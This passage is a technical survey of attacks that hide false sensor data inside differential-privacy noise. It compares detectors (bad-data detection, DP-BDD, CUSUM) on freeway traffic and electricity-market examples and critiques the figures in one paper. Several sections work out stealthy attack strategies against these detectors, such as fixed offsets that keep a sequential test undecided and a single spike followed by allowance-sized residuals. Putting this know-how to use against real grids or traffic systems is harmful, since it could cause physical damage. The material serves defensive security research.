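mean of fa − κ · (average score), with κ fixed at 6.77.

The defender now strictly prefers f⋆ when facing f⋆, because any other guess f1 raises the payoff by κ·D(f⋆‖f1). Against f⋆, every distribution gives the attacker a payoff of exactly 3.12, including honest reporting, which has a mean of 2.5 and an average score of −0.091. The attacker is also indifferent in the two-sensor game, where the defender tosses a coin and striking either sensor works equally well.

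The attacker's best reply isn't unique in the game with a limit either. Giraldo and colleagues write that an attacker who deviates from f⋆ gets a smaller payoff, but their proof shows only that the payoff is no larger. Every distribution with a mean of 3.80 has an average score of exactly 0.1 against the matching detector. For example, the attacker can add 1.30 to every honest answer, send 3.80 every time, or send the true total 99% of the time and 132 the rest.

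They also conclude that the detector will work even better against weaker attackers, such as those who can't see the raw data, but this doesn't always follow. An attacker who has only the intercepted answer can still add 1.30 to it, which does as much damage as f⋆ and has the same average score. Within a KL budget of 0.1, adding a constant could achieve only 0.97, but that figure assumes a detector that matches the attacker's choice. Adding 1.30 has a divergence of 0.171, so a defender who knew about it could catch it by switching detectors, unless they had already committed to the one for f⋆. The detector that matches this attack uses the shifted Laplace distribution and places no limit on the damage once the attacker adapts to it, so only f⋆ is stable for both sides, although other attacks do equally well against its detector.

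### Limits on alarms instead of scores

Giraldo and colleagues first present the leader–follower game with stealth defined as a limit on how far the detection rate may exceed the false-alarm rate. They later replace this with the limit on the average score. The equilibrium doesn't hold under the first definition, because an attacker can use rare but enormous values to raise the mean without limit against any detector. No detector is then better than another, and the game has no finite value.

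The two definitions can give different results even for modest attacks. Suppose the defender uses the matching detector on a single report and sets the threshold at about 10.3, which gives 1% false alarms. An attacker who sends 10.3 every time never triggers the detector, so they have a lower alarm rate than an honest server. The shift is 7.8, six times the equilibrium shift. The average score is about 1.06, ten times the limit, so a defender who added up the scores would soon notice the attack. But Theorem 4.1 does not protect a defender who judges each report separately against this attack.

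### Huber's worst-case pairs

Designing a test around the worst case is a much older idea than differential privacy. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, considers an analyst who has a model for each of two hypotheses but knows that neither is exact. The real data may come from any distribution in a neighbourhood of one model or the other. Huber finds the test that performs best against the worst distributions in these neighbourhoods. This has the structure of a zero-sum game in which the analyst commits first and the payoff is the probability of error, though the opponent is uncertainty rather than a person.

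The worst case is a pair of distributions, one from each neighbourhood, that are as hard as possible to tell apart, called a least favourable pair. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) gives the exact condition for such a pair. At every threshold, no other distribution in the neighbourhoods may produce more false alarms or more misses than the pair does. A pair that meets this condition for one observation also gives the best test for any number of observations.

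Giraldo and colleagues describe their attack as a least-favourable distribution, but it doesn't meet Huber's condition. With the threshold at 10.3, the defender misses f⋆ about 96% of the time, while an attacker who always sends 3.80 causes the same average damage and is never detected. The attack f⋆ is the hardest to detect only in terms of KL divergence, and so only over long runs. More generally, according to Gül, worst-case pairs exist for single observations if the neighbourhoods allow a fixed fraction of contaminated data, but not if KL divergence defines the neighbourhoods. In the KL case, the analyst can still find a best test for one observation by randomising some of its decisions, but that solution doesn't extend to several observations.

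Huber's test also treats extreme values in the opposite way, limiting the likelihood ratio above and below so that no single observation can decide the result. The matching detector has no such limit, and a report of 1,000 would score about 147. This is reasonable for a defender who is sure of f0, because honest Laplace noise of scale 2 practically never produces 1,000. But a single faulty sensor that sends 1,000 by accident would set off the alarm. A limit would prevent this, but it would also let an attacker send arbitrarily large values for a fixed score, as with the shifted Laplace guess. A defender therefore has to choose between tolerating honest outliers and keeping the average damage low.

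This choice matters because few defenders know f0 exactly. *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007) warns that standard tests can deteriorate quickly when the real distribution differs only moderately from the assumed one. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests*, extend Huber's approach to hypotheses that each cover many distributions. Their tests control false alarms even if someone has arbitrarily corrupted a fixed fraction of the data and the analyst decides during collection when to stop.

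### Cheating for Wi-Fi access

The 2020 game comes directly from a study of Wi-Fi. Giraldo and colleagues credit the idea of a worst-case attack distribution to earlier work by Cardenas, Radosavac and Baras on devices that take more than their share of a wireless channel. *An Analytic Framework for Modeling and Detecting Access Layer Misbehavior* (Radosavac, Moustakides and colleagues, 2008) sets out a full version of this game.

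Before sending, each Wi-Fi device waits for a random number of time slots, and the device with the shortest wait goes first. Honest devices choose the wait uniformly between 0 and a maximum W. A cheating device chooses short waits more often, and its neighbours have to distinguish this from luck. As with privacy noise, the honest distribution f0 is public because the system's rules specify it, and the attacker hides in the randomness that those rules require.

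Radosavac and colleagues hold the damage fixed and let the attacker maximise stealth, the reverse of the 2020 problem. They consider every distribution of waits that gives the cheater at least a certain share of the channel, which is equivalent to capping the average wait. The payoff is the average number of waits the detector must observe before deciding, given fixed limits on false alarms and misses. The attacker wants to raise this number and the defender wants to lower it. The worst-case attack multiplies the uniform distribution by an exponential factor that favours short waits, and the score is again linear.

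Suppose one cheater and one honest device share a channel, W is 32 slots, and the cheater takes 75% of the access. Its average wait must be about 5.3 slots, compared with 16 for the honest device. In the worst-case attack, waits close to zero are about 5.9 times as likely as they are for the honest device, and waits close to the maximum are about a sixtieth as likely. The average score is 0.79 per wait, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a million needs about 17 waits to catch the cheater.

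In this game, the detector directly affects the payoff, because a worse test takes longer to detect the worst-case attack. The proof therefore depends on the optimality of the likelihood-ratio test, whereas the 2020 proof cites that optimality but doesn't depend on it. Radosavac and colleagues also state that their saddle point holds only approximately, for small error rates.

### Spam filters and players with different aims

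Models of spam filtering and similar contests typically assume the worst case, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, but a few researchers have given each side its own aims. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives the filter and the spammer separate payoffs. The filter's payoff rises with correct decisions and falls with each feature of a message it measures. The spammer's payoff rises when spam gets through and falls with each change to a message, so the spammer won't alter an advert so much that it no longer sells anything.

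Dalvi and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium always exists in a special case, where each change to a message costs the spammer either one unit or an infinite amount. They do not compute one in practice, because that requires the exact probability of every possible message, and the number of strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that the opponent plays perfectly. Instead, they let each side move once. The spammer finds the best way around a filter that ignores the possibility of an attack, and the filter then adapts to that plan. The resulting filter is a best reply to that particular spammer, with no guarantee if the spammer moves again.

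Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, returned to equilibrium by restricting the form of the classifier. Both players move at the same time, and their costs conflict but are not exact opposites. Kanzow later found a flaw in their proof that the equilibrium is unique. The proof assumed that a property of two matrices carries over to their sum, which need not be true. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, corrected the conditions. An equilibrium exists if, among other things, both players' costs are suitably convex and their options form a bounded convex set. Uniqueness requires further conditions.

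Uniqueness matters in these games because if the filter plays its part of one equilibrium and the spammer plays their part of another, both may suffer arbitrarily large losses. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy of one player is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. The 2020 game avoids the problem by assuming that the defender cares only about the damage the attacker causes.

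Brückner and colleagues recommend a leader–follower model if the attacker has full information about the classifier. They consider that assumption pessimistic for email and credit cards, since companies don't publish their security measures in full. The order of moves matters less in the 2020 game, because it has a saddle point and so its value is the same whoever moves first.

### When the defender should randomise

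In the 2020 equilibrium, the attacker draws false totals at random but the defender uses one fixed detector. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, reach a different conclusion. In their game, an unknown user is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user. The attacker and defender move simultaneously. The attacker picks one of finitely many actions v, receives a reward R(v) even if caught, and loses a fixed amount c_d if the classifier flags the action. The defender loses what the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms.

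In most cases of interest, this game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies. If the defender always flags rewards above a certain threshold, the attacker stays just below it. The defender then wants to lower the threshold, and the attacker adjusts again. Eventually, false alarms outweigh the benefit of flagging, so the defender would rather stop, and large attacks become attractive again. The defender can avoid this cycle by choosing the threshold at random.

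Two conditions determine the equilibrium. The attacker must get the same expected payoff, R(v) minus c_d times the probability of detection, from every action they use. If the penalty for being caught, c_d, is 10, an action with a reward of 7 must be 20 percentage points more likely to trigger an alarm than one with a reward of 5. The defender must be indifferent between flagging and not flagging each action that they flag only some of the time, which requires the attacker to use those actions in proportion to how often ordinary users do. Dritsoula and colleagues summarise the result as an attacker who imitates only the most rewarding part of normal behaviour.

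The detection probability in this game rises linearly with the attacker's reward, just as the score Λ⋆ rises linearly with the false total. In both games, the defender makes the penalty for larger attacks grow at exactly the same rate as their reward. A yes-or-no alarm can achieve this only by randomising. The 2020 defender doesn't need to randomise, because the score is already continuous. Choosing at random between two guesses for f1 would be worse than using the average of the two densities, since the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

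| Game | Order of moves | Payoffs | Defender's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | Analyst commits first | Error probability, zero-sum | One fixed test |
| Radosavac and colleagues | Defender commits first | Time to detection, zero-sum | One fixed test |
| Dalvi and colleagues | One move each, in turn | Separate payoffs | Best reply to one attack |
| Brückner and colleagues | Simultaneous | Separate, partly opposed | One fixed classifier |
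| Dritsoula and colleagues | Simultaneous | Separate, but equivalent to zero-sum | Random threshold |
| Giraldo and colleagues | Defender commits first | Mean of the false value; the detector only limits the attacker's options | One fixed detector |

The same reasoning gives an equilibrium for the first definition of stealth, provided the reported values have an upper limit. Suppose the true total is 2.5 and the reader rejects any report more than 100 above it. The reader accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the attacker accepts a detection rate of up to 2%. With a fixed threshold, the attacker can overstate the total by 7.8 every time without causing an alarm. The reader could instead raise an alarm at random, with a probability of 1% for each unit by which the report exceeds 2.5. A report of 7.5 would then trigger an alarm 5% of the time. Counting reports below 2.5 as zero excess, honest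 reports have an average excess of 1, so the false-alarm rate is still 1%. To keep the detection rate within 2%, the attacker has to limit the average excess to 2, compared with at least 7.8 under the fixed threshold.

No detector with the same false-alarm rate can do better. The attacker can draw honest Laplace noise and remove any minus sign, so the false total is always above the truth. Every total above 2.5 is then twice as likely as under f0, so no detector can flag these reports more than twice as often as honest ones. Dritsoula and colleagues describe this attacker, who copies only the rewarding half of normal behaviour. The average shift is 2. For noise of scale b it is b, so halving ε doubles the damage here too.

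The result depends on the upper limit on reports. If the reader accepted totals up to 1,000 above the truth, an attacker could replace 1% of honest answers with the maximum and gain about 10 against any detector. The result also holds only when the reader judges each report separately. The chance that ten honest reports in a row all exceed the truth is about one in a thousand, so an attacker who kept removing the minus sign would soon be easy to detect.

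## Freeway traffic and electricity pricing: detecting bad data over time

A traffic control centre receives new readings every 30 seconds, so it can look for a pattern across many of them instead of judging each one alone. Giraldo and colleagues extend their worst-case attack and matching detector to such streams. They test the attack and detector on recorded data from a Californian freeway and on a simulated electricity market.

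### Predicting each reading

Operators of roads, power grids and factories commonly screen their sensors with bad-data detection (BDD). A model predicts the next reading, ŷ(k), from earlier readings and the physics of the system. The operator subtracts this prediction from the reading that arrives, ȳ(k), which already includes the privacy noise. The difference is the residual,

r(k) = ȳ(k) − ŷ(k),

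and BDD raises an alarm whenever |r(k)| exceeds a threshold τ.

The prediction gives the defender an independent estimate of what the answer should be, which the reader of a single published total lacked. The clean distribution f0 is now the distribution of the residual when nobody attacks. It combines the privacy noise with the model's ordinary errors, and the operator can estimate it from past records.

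An attacker who controls a sensor and knows the model can also calculate the prediction ŷ(k). If they report ŷ(k) + ηa(k), the residual is ηa(k), a number they choose. If honest residuals follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a false-alarm rate of 2% puts the threshold at 2.33σ. The attacker can report 2.33σ above the prediction every time and never cause an alarm. BDD keeps no record of past residuals, so it can't detect that they are repeatedly large and in the same direction.

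False residuals can also build up into a much larger error. After each reading, the model moves its estimate by a fraction Q of the residual, and the next prediction starts from the new estimate. The attacker can then report a reading above that prediction too.

### Adding up the evidence

The detector that Giraldo and colleagues propose, DP-BDD, keeps a running total of the evidence. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The total λ starts at zero, and each residual adds its log-likelihood ratio, or score:

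λ(k+1) = λ(k) + ln( f1(r(k)) / f0(r(k)) ).

The test has two thresholds. If the total rises above the upper one, τU, the defender raises an alarm. If it falls below the lower one, τL, the defender concludes that the sensor is honest. Otherwise, the defender waits for another reading. When f0 and f1 describe the data correctly and the residuals are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

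As before, f1 is the defender's guess at the attack distribution, and the attacker knows this guess. Stealth now means keeping the test undecided for an average of at least Td readings, and the attacker wants the largest average residual that allows this.

Wald's identity turns this into the earlier constraint. It equates the average total when the test stops with the average number of readings, N, multiplied by the average score per reading. Under attack, the total ends near τU with probability Pd, the detection rate, and near τL otherwise. Therefore

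average N = [ Pd·τU + (1 − Pd)·τL ] / (average score).

Giraldo and colleagues treat the numerator as fixed, because the defender sets the thresholds to achieve chosen error rates. Keeping the average N above Td then means keeping the average score low:

average score ≤ γ̃, where γ̃ = [ Pd·τU + (1 − Pd)·τL ] / Td.

This constraint is the same as in the game over a single total, except that γ̃ replaces γ. The solution in Theorem 5.1 of the paper is therefore also the exponentially reweighted distribution, and the saddle-point proof is the same.

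Suppose the defender wants 2% false alarms and a 98% detection rate. Wald's approximations put the thresholds at about 3.89 and −3.89, so the numerator is 0.98 × 3.89 − 0.02 × 3.89, or 3.74. An attacker who wants to stay undetected for two hours, with one reading every 30 seconds, needs Td = 240. The average score can then be at most 3.74/240, or 0.0156. With normal residuals, the largest shift within that limit is √(2 × 0.0156)·σ, or about 0.18σ, compared with the 2.33σ that BDD allows. An attacker who wants to stay undetected for a whole day is limited to about 0.05σ, because the largest shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the time.

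### Half the assumed shift

With normal noise, the worst-case distribution f1 is the honest distribution moved up by some amount m. The score of a residual r is then

Λ(r) = (m/σ²) · (r − m/2).

The two curves have equal height halfway between their centres, so a residual of m/2 is equally likely under both. Residuals above m/2 raise the total evidence, and residuals below m/2 lower it. An attacker who keeps the average residual at m/2 therefore adds no evidence on average.

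This attacker shows a gap in the theorem. The numerator in Wald's identity depends on the attack through Pd, so it is fixed only if the attacker uses the distribution that the defender assumed. When the average score is zero, the average final total is also zero, so with symmetric thresholds the test ends in an alarm half the time, not 98% of the time. The formula for N then becomes zero divided by zero, but another of Wald's identities gives N. If the attacker adds normal noise of the usual size around m/2, N is about 490 readings, or four hours in the example.

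The attacker can do better by leaving the noise out. If they report exactly m/2 above the prediction each time, every score is zero, so the total never changes and the test never reaches a decision. An operator could catch this attack by checking whether the residuals vary as much as they should, but neither BDD nor DP-BDD makes that check.

With a smaller offset, the total tends to drift down towards the lower threshold. At m/4, the test in the example ends in an alarm only one time in eight, and otherwise the defender concludes that the sensor is honest. That conclusion suits the attacker even better than an undecided test, but Theorem 5.1 defines stealth only in terms of keeping the test undecided. An operator who monitors continuously would start a new test after each decision and would eventually catch this attacker, after about a day on average.

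### A false traffic jam on Interstate 880

The traffic data come from the Mobile Century experiment on Interstate 880 in California, where 27 loop detectors cover about 11 miles. A loop detector is a coil in the road surface whose current changes when a vehicle passes over it. Every 30 seconds, it reports how many vehicles passed and how much of the time a vehicle was above it.

The control centre converts the counts into a flow, in vehicles per hour per lane, and then into a density, in vehicles per mile per lane. On a clear road, it divides the flow by the speed of 65 miles per hour. Congestion begins at a density of about 30. Flow then falls as density rises, so the centre instead divides the flow by 11.6 and subtracts the result from 193, the density at a standstill. To predict the next density in a stretch of road, the centre adds the vehicles that entered, subtracts those that left,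 and corrects the result with the latest residual.

Differential privacy here protects a single vehicle's trip, and a commuter who drives the same road every day makes a new trip each time. A vehicle passes each detector once per trip, so changing the trip can at most move the vehicle from one 30-second count to another at each detector. The sensitivity therefore doesn't grow with the length of the recording. One vehicle in 30 seconds on a four-lane road counts as 30 vehicles per hour per lane. Giraldo and colleagues arrive at a sensitivity of 196 over all 27 detectors. They add Gaussian noise to each flow, with ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.000035.

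The attacker controls 15 neighbouring traffic detectors from 11:50 a.m. to 1:50 p.m., while traffic is moving freely, and wants operators to see a jam. The bad-data detectors allow 2% false alarms, and the attacker accepts a detection rate up to one percentage point higher. Without privacy noise, the attack raises the estimated density by 2.37 vehicles per mile per lane. With privacy noise and BDD, it raises the estimate by 38.3, enough on its own to make an empty road look congested. At one traffic detector, the false jam appears in less than an hour.

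When DP-BDD replaces BDD, the same detector shows slight congestion but no jam. Giraldo and colleagues give no average impact for this attack, but they plot its largest impact against ε. The vertical axis runs to about 400 vehicles per mile per lane for BDD and about 60 for DP-BDD, which suggests that DP-BDD reduces the damage several times over when privacy is strict. However, traffic at a standstill has a density of only 193, so an operator could reject the highest values on the BDD graph as physically impossible.

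The size of the noise explains much of the result. Giraldo and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1,406 vehicles per hour per lane. On a clear road at 65 miles per hour, this is about 22 vehicles per mile per lane, nearly as much as the density at which congestion begins. Counting only the privacy noise, an attacker facing BDD can report about 50 vehicles per mile per lane above the prediction every time. Under the two-hour version of DP-BDD worked out above, the average offset is about 4. The effect of these reading offsets on the estimate also depends on the correction Q and the flow of traffic.

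### Checking the traffic figures

The reported noise doesn't match the stated privacy level. With a sensitivity of 196, the stated δ and ε = 0.4, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives about 2,244, but the reported noise is 1,406. To get 1,406, ε would have to be about 0.64. The formula is known to add more noise than necessary, but that doesn't explain the difference, because an exact calculation for a noise of 1,406 at ε = 0.4 gives a δ of about 0.0001, three times the stated value. If the damage grows in proportion to the noise, using the formula's amount would raise the impact from 38.3 to about 61, so the experiment probably understates the attack's impact.

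The paper's definition of impact also has a problem. The formula sums the squared deviations over all attacked detectors and time steps, takes the square root, and then divides by the number of terms. With 15 detectors and 240 time steps, or 3,600 terms, a steady deviation of 60 vehicles per mile per lane would give an impact of 1, and an impact of 38.3 would require a deviation of about 2,300. The reported figures make sense only if the division belongs inside the square root, which would give the root-mean-square deviation.

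Giraldo and colleagues use the graph to argue that operators can give up a little privacy in return for much less damage. They write that, with Laplace noise, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.4 increases privacy by 18% and reduces the largest impact by about 75%. But a larger ε means less privacy. To support the 18%, they compare e^0.1 and e^0.2, which they give as 1.102 and 1.284, but e^0.2 is 1.221, and 1.284 is e^0.25.

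The right comparison is between e^0.1 = 1.105 and e^0.4 = 1.492, so the limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of an output becomes 35% looser. The theory predicts the 75% reduction, because the attacker's shift is proportional to 1/ε and ε has quadrupled. Raising ε does limit the attacker, but it gives up more privacy than the paper suggests.

The paper's conclusion also describes attacks as orders of magnitude more harmful to systems with differential privacy than to systems without it. In the main traffic experiment, the ratio is 38.3 to 2.37, or about 16.

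Their advice to prefer Gaussian noise on this road is better supported. Laplace noise depends on the plain sum of the changes at all 27 detectors. If every stretch has about 4.5 lanes, the number implied by the Gaussian sensitivity of 196, that sum is 1,440. At ε = 0.4, the standard deviation of the Laplace noise is then about 5,100, more than twice the 2,244 required for Gaussian noise. A positive δ therefore gives the attacker much less noise in which to hide false data.

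### How false demand creates a real surplus

The second experiment simulates an electricity market for an urban area with 1,405 households. Every half hour, an operator sets a price to balance supply and demand. Generators produce more when the price rises, while households cut back on flexible uses such as laundry. If E(k) is supply minus demand, the price follows the rule

u(k) = u(k−1) − K·E(k−1),

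where K controls how strongly the operator reacts. A shortage makes E negative, so the price goes up. (Giraldo and colleagues define the mismatch as demand minus supply, but their prediction formula uses supply minus demand, which is the version that works in this rule with a positive K.)

The operator measures demand with smart meters, whose detailed readings can reveal which appliances a household is using. Each meter therefore adds a small amount of random noise to its reading, equal to the difference between two draws from a gamma distribution. The noise from all 1,405 meters adds up to Laplace noise. One meter's noise gives a household little protection, so schemes of this kind normally encrypt the readings and let the operator decrypt only the total.

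Suppose an attacker makes demand look 1 megawatt (MW) higher than it is. The operator sees a shortage and raises the price. Households use less and generators produce more, and the price keeps rising until the reported shortage disappears. At that point, real supply exceeds real demand by 1 MW. On a real grid, a large mismatch changes the frequency of the current, which can damage equipment and cause protective relays to disconnect it.

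The detector makes this harder by comparing the reported mismatch with a prediction based on the price. As the price rises, the model predicts a surplus, so the residual grows if the attacker keeps reporting a balanced market. The prediction comes from a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a model with noisy measurements. As on the freeway, the filter corrects its estimate by a fraction Q of each residual. If the model is accurate and the attacker keeps the average residual at h, the paper's equations imply that the market settles with a mismatch of (1 + Q)·h. For Q between 0 and 1, each megawatt of undetected false residual causes between one and two megawatts of real mismatch.

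Giraldo and colleagues deliberately give the detector an imperfect model. In the model, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, while the simulated households follow a different pattern. They set the false-alarm rate at 5%, or one false alarm every ten hours with half-hourly readings, and start the attack after eight days.

Without privacy noise, even the worst attack has little effect. At ε = 0.1, the attack on BDD causes a large mismatch, and the attack on DP-BDD causes a smaller one overall. Stricter privacy (a smaller ε) allows larger deviations, as in the freeway example. The text gives no numerical values for either detector. The graph in Giraldo and colleagues' slides covers ε from 0.01 to 1 and shows impacts on a scale up to about 100 MW. Shared among 1,405 households, 100 MW would be about 71 kilowatts (kW) each, many times what a home normally uses. The simulation assumes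 that supply rises linearly with price, without an upper limit, so results near the top of this scale probably reflect the model more than any real grid.

The amount of noise is also hard to check, because its scale is T·x_max/ε and the paper uses T in two ways. Here x_max is the most power one household can draw. In the pricing model, T is the half-hour interval. With a maximum of 5 kW and ε = 0.1, the scale would then be only 25 kW, too little to hide a mismatch of several megawatts. Elsewhere in the paper, T is the number of readings that the privacy guarantee covers. For one day of half-hourly readings, the scale would be 2.4 MW, which fits the results much better. The noise would then be about as large as the area's total consumption, so the operator would have trouble setting sensible prices even without an attack.

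### How much of the gain comes from memory

In both experiments, DP-BDD differs from BDD by scoring residuals with a likelihood ratio and adding up the scores over time. The experiments change both at once, so they can't show which one reduces the damage.

For normal noise, we can separate the effect of the likelihood ratio from the effect of adding up evidence over time. If a defender applies the likelihood ratio to one reading at a time, the score rises with the residual, so the test is an alarm on high values. BDD splits its 2% of false alarms between high and low values, while this test can use all of them on the high side. That lowers the threshold from 2.33σ to 2.05σ and reduces the attacker's offset by only 12%, and the defender then needs a second test for attacks that lower the readings. Most of the improvement to 0.18σ must therefore come from adding up the evidence.

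Control engineers already had detectors with memory, the most common being the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which dates from the 1950s. It subtracts a fixed allowance from each residual and adds up the results, resets the total to zero if it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. The score in DP-BDD is a linear function of the residual for any type of noise, so apart from a scale factor, its total is also a sum of residuals with a fixed allowance subtracted from each. For normal noise, the allowance is m/2. If the defender sets the lower threshold of DP-BDD at zero and restarts the test whenever the total reaches it, DP-BDD becomes a CUSUM test. The game theory provides a reason for choosing a linear score and a way to set the allowance, but an ordinary CUSUM detector with a similar allowance would do almost the same job.

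Giraldo and Cardenas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, had already studied whether detectors benefit from remembering past residuals. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) surveyed earlier detectors and found that the vast majority judged each residual separately. They then compared a test of that kind with CUSUM, which accumulates residuals over time, on a room-sized water treatment plant without differential privacy. In one attack, a pump kept adding acid to the water while reporting that it was off, and only CUSUM detected it.

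In another experiment, the attacker made a tank's water level appear lower than it was, so that the tank would overflow. Against the memoryless test, 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes could spill a large amount of water, unless the threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. CUSUM prevented a spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues concluded that tests with memory limit stealthy attacks better at the same false alarm rate. BDD was still a reasonable baseline because it reflected common practice, but a comparison with CUSUM was needed to show what DP-BDD adds.

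The table shows the largest steady offset that an attacker can maintain without ever causing an alarm, if honest residuals are normally distributed. The water plant's version of CUSUM adds up the absolute values of the residuals, so its allowance has to exceed the average absolute value of an honest residual, which is 0.80σ.

| Detector | Largest steady offset without an alarm |
|---|---|
| BDD, 2% false alarms | 2.33σ |
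| Likelihood ratio on one reading, 2% false alarms | 2.05σ |
| CUSUM on the size of the residual | at least 0.80σ |
| DP-BDD set for a two-hour attack | 0.09σ |

DP-BDD's figure is half the shift of 0.18σ, as explained above. The attacker can also use up the defender's tolerance all at once, a tactic that Urbina and colleagues describe against CUSUM. The attacker first sends one very large value that brings the total just up to the threshold, then keeps every later residual equal to the allowance. Against DP-BDD in the two-hour example, the first residual could be 22σ. The offset then averages about 0.18σ over the two hours, the same as in the equilibrium attack, but most of the damage from the spike comes at once. BDD would catch that spike immediately, so it makes sense to run both tests.

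The false-alarm rates, by contrast, make the comparison unfair to DP-BDD. For BDD, a 2% rate means one false alarm in every 50 readings, or one every 25 minutes at each detector. For DP-BDD, Theorem 5.1 defines the rate per completed test. If a test takes two hours on average, a 2% rate means one false alarm about every four days. Urbina and colleagues recommend comparing detection methods by the average time between false alarms for this reason. If the traffic experiment used the rate per test, DP-BDD achieved its result with far fewer false alarms, and an operator could make it even stricter.

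Neither experiment ran on a live system. The traffic experiment adds simulated attacks to recorded data, which is suitable for measuring false alarms but leaves out how drivers and operators would react. Control centres use traffic density to time the signals at freeway entrances and set tolls, so a falsely reported jam could change the real traffic that the next prediction depends on. The pricing experiment includes this kind of reaction, but all of its consumers and generators are simulated.

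### Detectors since 2020

No published work appears to compare DP-BDD with CUSUM or to test DP-BDD on a working road network or power grid. Later researchers have mostly changed the problem or designed a different defence. *Privacy, Security, and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private CPES Data* (2021) warns that applying differential privacy to energy data without analysing usefulness, privacy and security can help an attacker inject false data. It criticises anomaly-detection defences for failing to minimise the damage while keeping the data private and useful. It proposes instead choosing the privacy parameters with the attack in mind, which limits the noise an attacker can hide false data in before any detector is used.

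*False Noise Attack Detection for differentially-private distributed control of microgrids* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2025) covers small power networks whose devices exchange noisy messages to agree on how much power to produce or store. A malicious device can disguise a false value as the noise required for privacy. Each device uses a Kalman filter to estimate its neighbours' decisions and calculates a suspicion score from the entropy, or unpredictability, of the residuals. If the score leaves its normal range, the neighbours vote on whether the device is malicious.

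The privacy noise in these networks shrinks over time. At each step, a device cancels the random term from the previous step and adds a new one on a smaller scale. The sum of a device's honest noise therefore approaches zero, whereas the noise on a freeway sensor stays the same size. Ye and colleagues object that detectors based on KL divergence need to know the statistics of the attack, which their own detector doesn't. They prove that their method can detect three types of attack and test it in simulations. DP-BDD avoids the need to know the attack's statistics by assuming the worst case, but its guarantee depends on having the right f0 and a suitable budget.

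Researchers use CUSUM as a benchmark for detecting false data in systems without differential privacy. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) compares a new detector with a version of CUSUM that uses a watermark, a small secret signal added to the system's commands so that its absence from the sensor data reveals tampering. The new detector is more accurate in the reported trials, although only CUSUM is designed to detect attacks as quickly as possible. According to the paper, CUSUM may do worse when the noise isn't Gaussian, which matters for any system that uses Laplace noise.

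Other researchers add privacy noise to stop the detector itself from leaking information. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, add Laplace noise to both the CUSUM total and its threshold, so that the time of an alarm reveals little about any single reading. They prove limits on false alarms and delays, and show that with weak privacy requirements the detector is nearly as fast as ordinary CUSUM. Ravi, Scaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Communication of Measurement Anomalies in the Smart Grid*, let an outside company check a power grid for bad data without learning how much electricity customers use, because the grid operator releases only a noisy version of the test statistic. Both designs add the noise after the readings reach the defender, so an attacker who controls a sensor can't pass off false values as privacy noise.

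## One false record in a private total: limits on any detector

An attacker who can only add or alter one record in a central database cannot control the noise, because the server adds it afterwards. In this setting, the definition of DP limits how well a detector can work if it sees only the published result.

### The cap on detection

Let x be the honest database and x′ the same database with one false record. A detector reads the published total and raises an alarm if it falls in some set S, such as all totals above 10. The false-alarm rate is Pr[M(x) ∈ S], and the detection rate is Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]. Since x and x′ differ in only one person's data, the definition of DP gives

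detection rate ≤ e^ε · (false-alarm rate) + δ.

When ε = 0.4 and δ = 0, a detector's chance of catching a single false record is at most e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 times its false-alarm rate. With a 2% false-alarm rate, it can catch at most about 3% of these attacks.

This cap applies to every detector, however sophisticated, because no further computation on a differentially private output can undo its privacy guarantee (Ünsal and Önen, 2022, *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy*). An alarm is a computation on that output, so the same inequality applies to it. The inequality holds for each pair of databases separately, so it limits even a defender who knows every honest record and the exact false value to look for.

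Accepting more false alarms helps only up to a point. Applying the definition to the outcomes that don't trigger an alarm gives a second limit:

detection rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − false-alarm rate − δ).

Together, the two limits keep the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates below 20 percentage points at ε = 0.4 and δ = 0. The gap reaches its maximum only when the false-alarm rate is 40%.

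A defender looking for one false record faces the same problem as a membership-inference attacker, who reads a published result and tries to tell whether a particular record is in the data. Both have to distinguish two databases that differ in one record, so noise that prevents the attack must also hinder the defender. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents a method that sets the noise so that a privacy attacker's detection rate stays below a chosen level at a false-positive rate of 1%, 5% or 10%. At the same level of risk, this produces more accurate models than the standard way of setting the noise. But the chosen level also limits the detection rate of a defender who looks for one false record in the same output.

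### Where the cap stops

The cap doesn't cover an attacker who replaces the output, because the reader then receives a number that the server's mechanism didn't produce. For the four-person total with ε = 0.5 and 1% false alarms, the cap on the detection rate is 1.65%. The replacement attacks on that total had detection rates of about 4% for a stealth budget of 0.1 and 36% for a budget of 2.

The false record also must not change the total by more than the sensitivity Δ, which is 1 for the four-person total. A server can enforce this by lowering any submitted value above 1 to 1. The damage is then at most 1 for any ε. Stricter privacy makes the false record harder to detect but no more harmful, whereas halving ε doubles the damage from an attacker who replaces the output.

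If the server doesn't enforce the range, someone can submit 100. The total then moves by 100, far more than the noise can hide, so the cap on detection no longer applies. The privacy guarantee also fails for anyone whose real value is that large, because the server set the noise for values of at most 1.

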